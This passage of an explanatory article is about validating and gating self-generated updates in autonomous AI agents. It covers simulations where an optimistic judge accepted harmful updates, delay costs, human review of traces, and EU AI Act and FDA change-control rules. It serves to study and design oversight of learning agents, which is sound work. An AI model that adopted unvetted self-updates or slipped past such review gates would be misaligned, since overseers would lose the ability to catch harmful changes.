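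A larger sample does not correct a biased judge either. In simulations for *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, a naive acceptance rule that relied on a much too optimistic judge accepted harmful updates in 2,997 of 3,000 campaigns, each with ten proposed updates. The result was the same with samples of 5,000 and 80,000.

### Whether the delay is worth it

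*AGENTREL05-BP02 Facilitate reliable adaptation through evaluation-driven improvement cycles*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends that changes be "validated before deployed, not modified at runtime". According to the guidance, an agent that modifies itself while working gets faster feedback, but the feedback is noisy and one bad automatic update can affect every running copy.

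The case against slow gates is that much of the benefit of learning is lost during the delay. The voucher mistake costs the shop $4,000 a day, so a three-day gate costs it $12,000. The delay is worse for problems that change quickly, such as fraud, where fraudsters may have moved on to another trick before the agent learns about the last one.

But bad lessons are also expensive. The shop's mistaken handover instruction cost nearly $12,000 a day in staff time, about as much as delaying the voucher lesson for three days.

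Lin and colleagues measured this trade-off in trading tasks. Adding safeguards to the process for accepting updates cut the rate of harmful acceptances from 12.4% to 6.2% but raised the rate of missed improvements from zero to 16.5%. The safeguards seem to have been worthwhile, since agents with them still did better on unseen tasks on average. They worked mainly by reducing the number of updates accepted, not by making validation more accurate. Validation tests agreed with results on unseen tasks only about 56% of the time with or without safeguards. Trading results are noisy and each agent had only five chances to update, so the balance could be different for refunds.

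Some stages of a gate can also be fast. Cursor tests each new version of its coding agent within a cycle of about five hours. The shop could run automatic tests every night and require staff approval only for lessons that affect payments, identity checks or addresses. If a new kind of fraud appears, the shop could immediately send suspicious refunds to staff while the agent's lesson goes through the gate.

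Verheyden (2026), in *AI is eating the AI engineering loop*, a post for the monitoring company Langfuse, argues that teams can automate most of the work but should keep reading a sample of traces themselves. A fully automated loop optimises towards a target that is incomplete and becomes outdated, and a person who reads only the traces flagged by software sees only what the software was set up to detect. Langfuse sells tools for reading traces, and the post does not compare automated loops with supervised ones. The GPT-4o case gives the argument some support, since people noticed something that the tests had missed. But OpenAI released the update anyway, so human review is useful only if the reviewers can stop a release.

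### Rules for systems that keep learning

The EU AI Act has two provisions specifically for systems that continue to learn after release, but they apply only to those it classes as high-risk. That class generally includes agents that screen job applicants or assess people's credit, but probably not the refund agent.

Article 15 covers feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. If a lending agent wrongly rejects most applicants from one district, its records will contain few successful loans there and won't show whether the rejected applicants would have repaid. The agent may then learn to reject even more. The provider must eliminate or reduce the risk of such loops as far as possible and take suitable measures against any that occur.

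Under Article 43, a high-risk system must go through a conformity assessment to show that it meets the Act's requirements, and must do so again after a substantial modification. Changes to a learning system do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation for the first assessment. A lender could therefore plan monthly retraining within stated limits, but the exception would not cover anything the system learned to do outside them.

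These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, delayed the duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar arrangement for medical devices, under a law that Congress passed in December 2022. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its device. Under FDA guidance for AI software, finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, the plan should describe the planned changes, set out a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer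 can make the changes it covers without a new submission. For example, the maker of software that checks photographs for skin cancer might plan to retrain it for a new camera, with a minimum accuracy that each version must reach. The plan could not add treatment recommendations, because the changes must stay within the device's intended use.

Both arrangements let a regulator or assessor examine the limits and the testing method once instead of every update. They suit scheduled retraining for a fixed purpose better than an agent that writes notes whose content nobody foresaw. The provider of such an agent could specify which subjects its notes may cover, which tests they must pass and which actions they may never affect, but it is unclear how much detail regulators would require.
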